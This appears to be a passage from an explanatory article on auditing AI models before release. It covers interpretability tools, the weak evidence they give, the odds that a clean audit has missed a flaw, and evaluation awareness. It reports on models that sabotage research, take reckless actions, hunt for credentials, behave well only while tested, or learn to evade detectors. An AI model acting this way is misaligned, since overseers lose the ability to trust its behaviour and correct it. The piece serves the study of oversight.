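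The monitoring changed how Anthropic trained the model, since the company sometimes fixed problems it found through the features, but its recent decisions about release and risk had other grounds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The June card for Mythos 5 reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, but Anthropic still judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of the previous model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic still released the model.

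### Whether the internal tools add to the transcript

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme tested how much such tools add. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they had an AI investigator find unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and run experiments to explain it. Each experiment changed the prompt and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common over 30 responses. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, so the experiment was to rename them.

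Other agents then had to predict the results. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also query the model's activations up to five times, using a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that translates activations into sentences. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held across two audited models and three families of predictor, despite several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

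The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other. This is the same gap between what a model represents and what it relies on, here for behaviour that nobody planted.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that something like writing code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation. They still conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the findings with those of someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the "strategic manipulation" feature contributed.

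### Convincing other people

Even a correct reading of a model's internals has to persuade people before they will act on it. Redwood Research's essay on legible evidence considers an extreme case in which a well-tested tool indicates that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. The essay argues that this would not convince enough people to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model. A probe for deception that is active at suspicious moments would have the same problem.

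According to the essay, tools that examine a model's internals still have several uses. They can help auditors find an input that makes the model do something anyone would recognise as bad, although an auditor who searches long enough might make any model look bad. They can also provide evidence about how to interpret behaviour people have already seen, such as whether a model sabotaged an experiment deliberately. A company's staff could take precautions based on evidence that wouldn't convince outsiders, and the company could commit in advance to act on a particular reading from these tools.

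One reader replied that interpretability researchers should treat the essay as a challenge to explain their evidence better. That could help when the methods are unfamiliar, but not when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for the feature that reduced credential hunting when steered in either direction. Another reader questioned the essay's suggestion that developers could improve their training methods by repeatedly checking them against a detector, since this may teach models to evade the detector.

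The argument is an untested judgement about how people react, but it fits Anthropic's published examples because each pairs a feature with an action that readers can see in the transcript. The advance commitment seems the most promising exception for a pre-release audit. To make such a commitment, a company would need to know how often its tool raises false alarms on sound models. AuditBench can't provide that figure because all of its models have a planted behaviour.

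### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something had there been something to find. Take a purely hypothetical set of 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious hidden flaw. Suppose that the audit wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound models, so 810 of them pass. What a pass means then depends on the miss rate, the share of flawed models that the audit fails to flag:

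| Miss rate (hypothetical) | Flawed models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90 | 10.0% |

Before the audit, the chance of a flaw was 10%. If the audit misses 5% of flawed models, a pass nearly rules out a flaw. If it misses 90%, it flags sound and flawed models equally often, so a pass leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%. A developer who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell how much a pass lowers that chance.

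On the AuditBench models that learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confessing, audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across the tools, a miss rate of 77.8%. In the hypothetical set, an audit with that miss rate that found nothing would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to just 8.8%. The comparison is rough, because an agent that makes ten guesses isn't judging whether the model is safe.

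Running more audits helps if they miss different flaws. Two methods that each miss half of the flaws would together miss a quarter if their failures were independent, but still half if they missed the same ones. There is some evidence that different methods catch different flaws. The AuditBench agent detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts when given summaries from Petri, compared with 17 when using chat alone. But for a behaviour involving animal welfare, it succeeded 37 times with the summaries and 60 times with chat alone.

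Anthropic tested a version of its own pre-release audit on five variants of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge them. He identified all five models correctly. The tester's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The tester had recorded clear examples for the other two, including statements of intent, but these were lost in summaries and averages over thousands of transcripts.

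Catching all three saboteurs is a good result, but an auditor who missed half of all saboteurs would still catch three in a row 12.5% of the time. These saboteurs also made no effort to hide. A model that recognises a test might behave well until it is over, which would raise the miss rate for the models that matter most. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlighted a figure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

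A developer can estimate how often its audits miss flaws by planting flaws in copies of its own model and giving them to auditors alongside untouched copies. The estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so planted flaws may be easier to find than a habit that emerged more diffusely in training.
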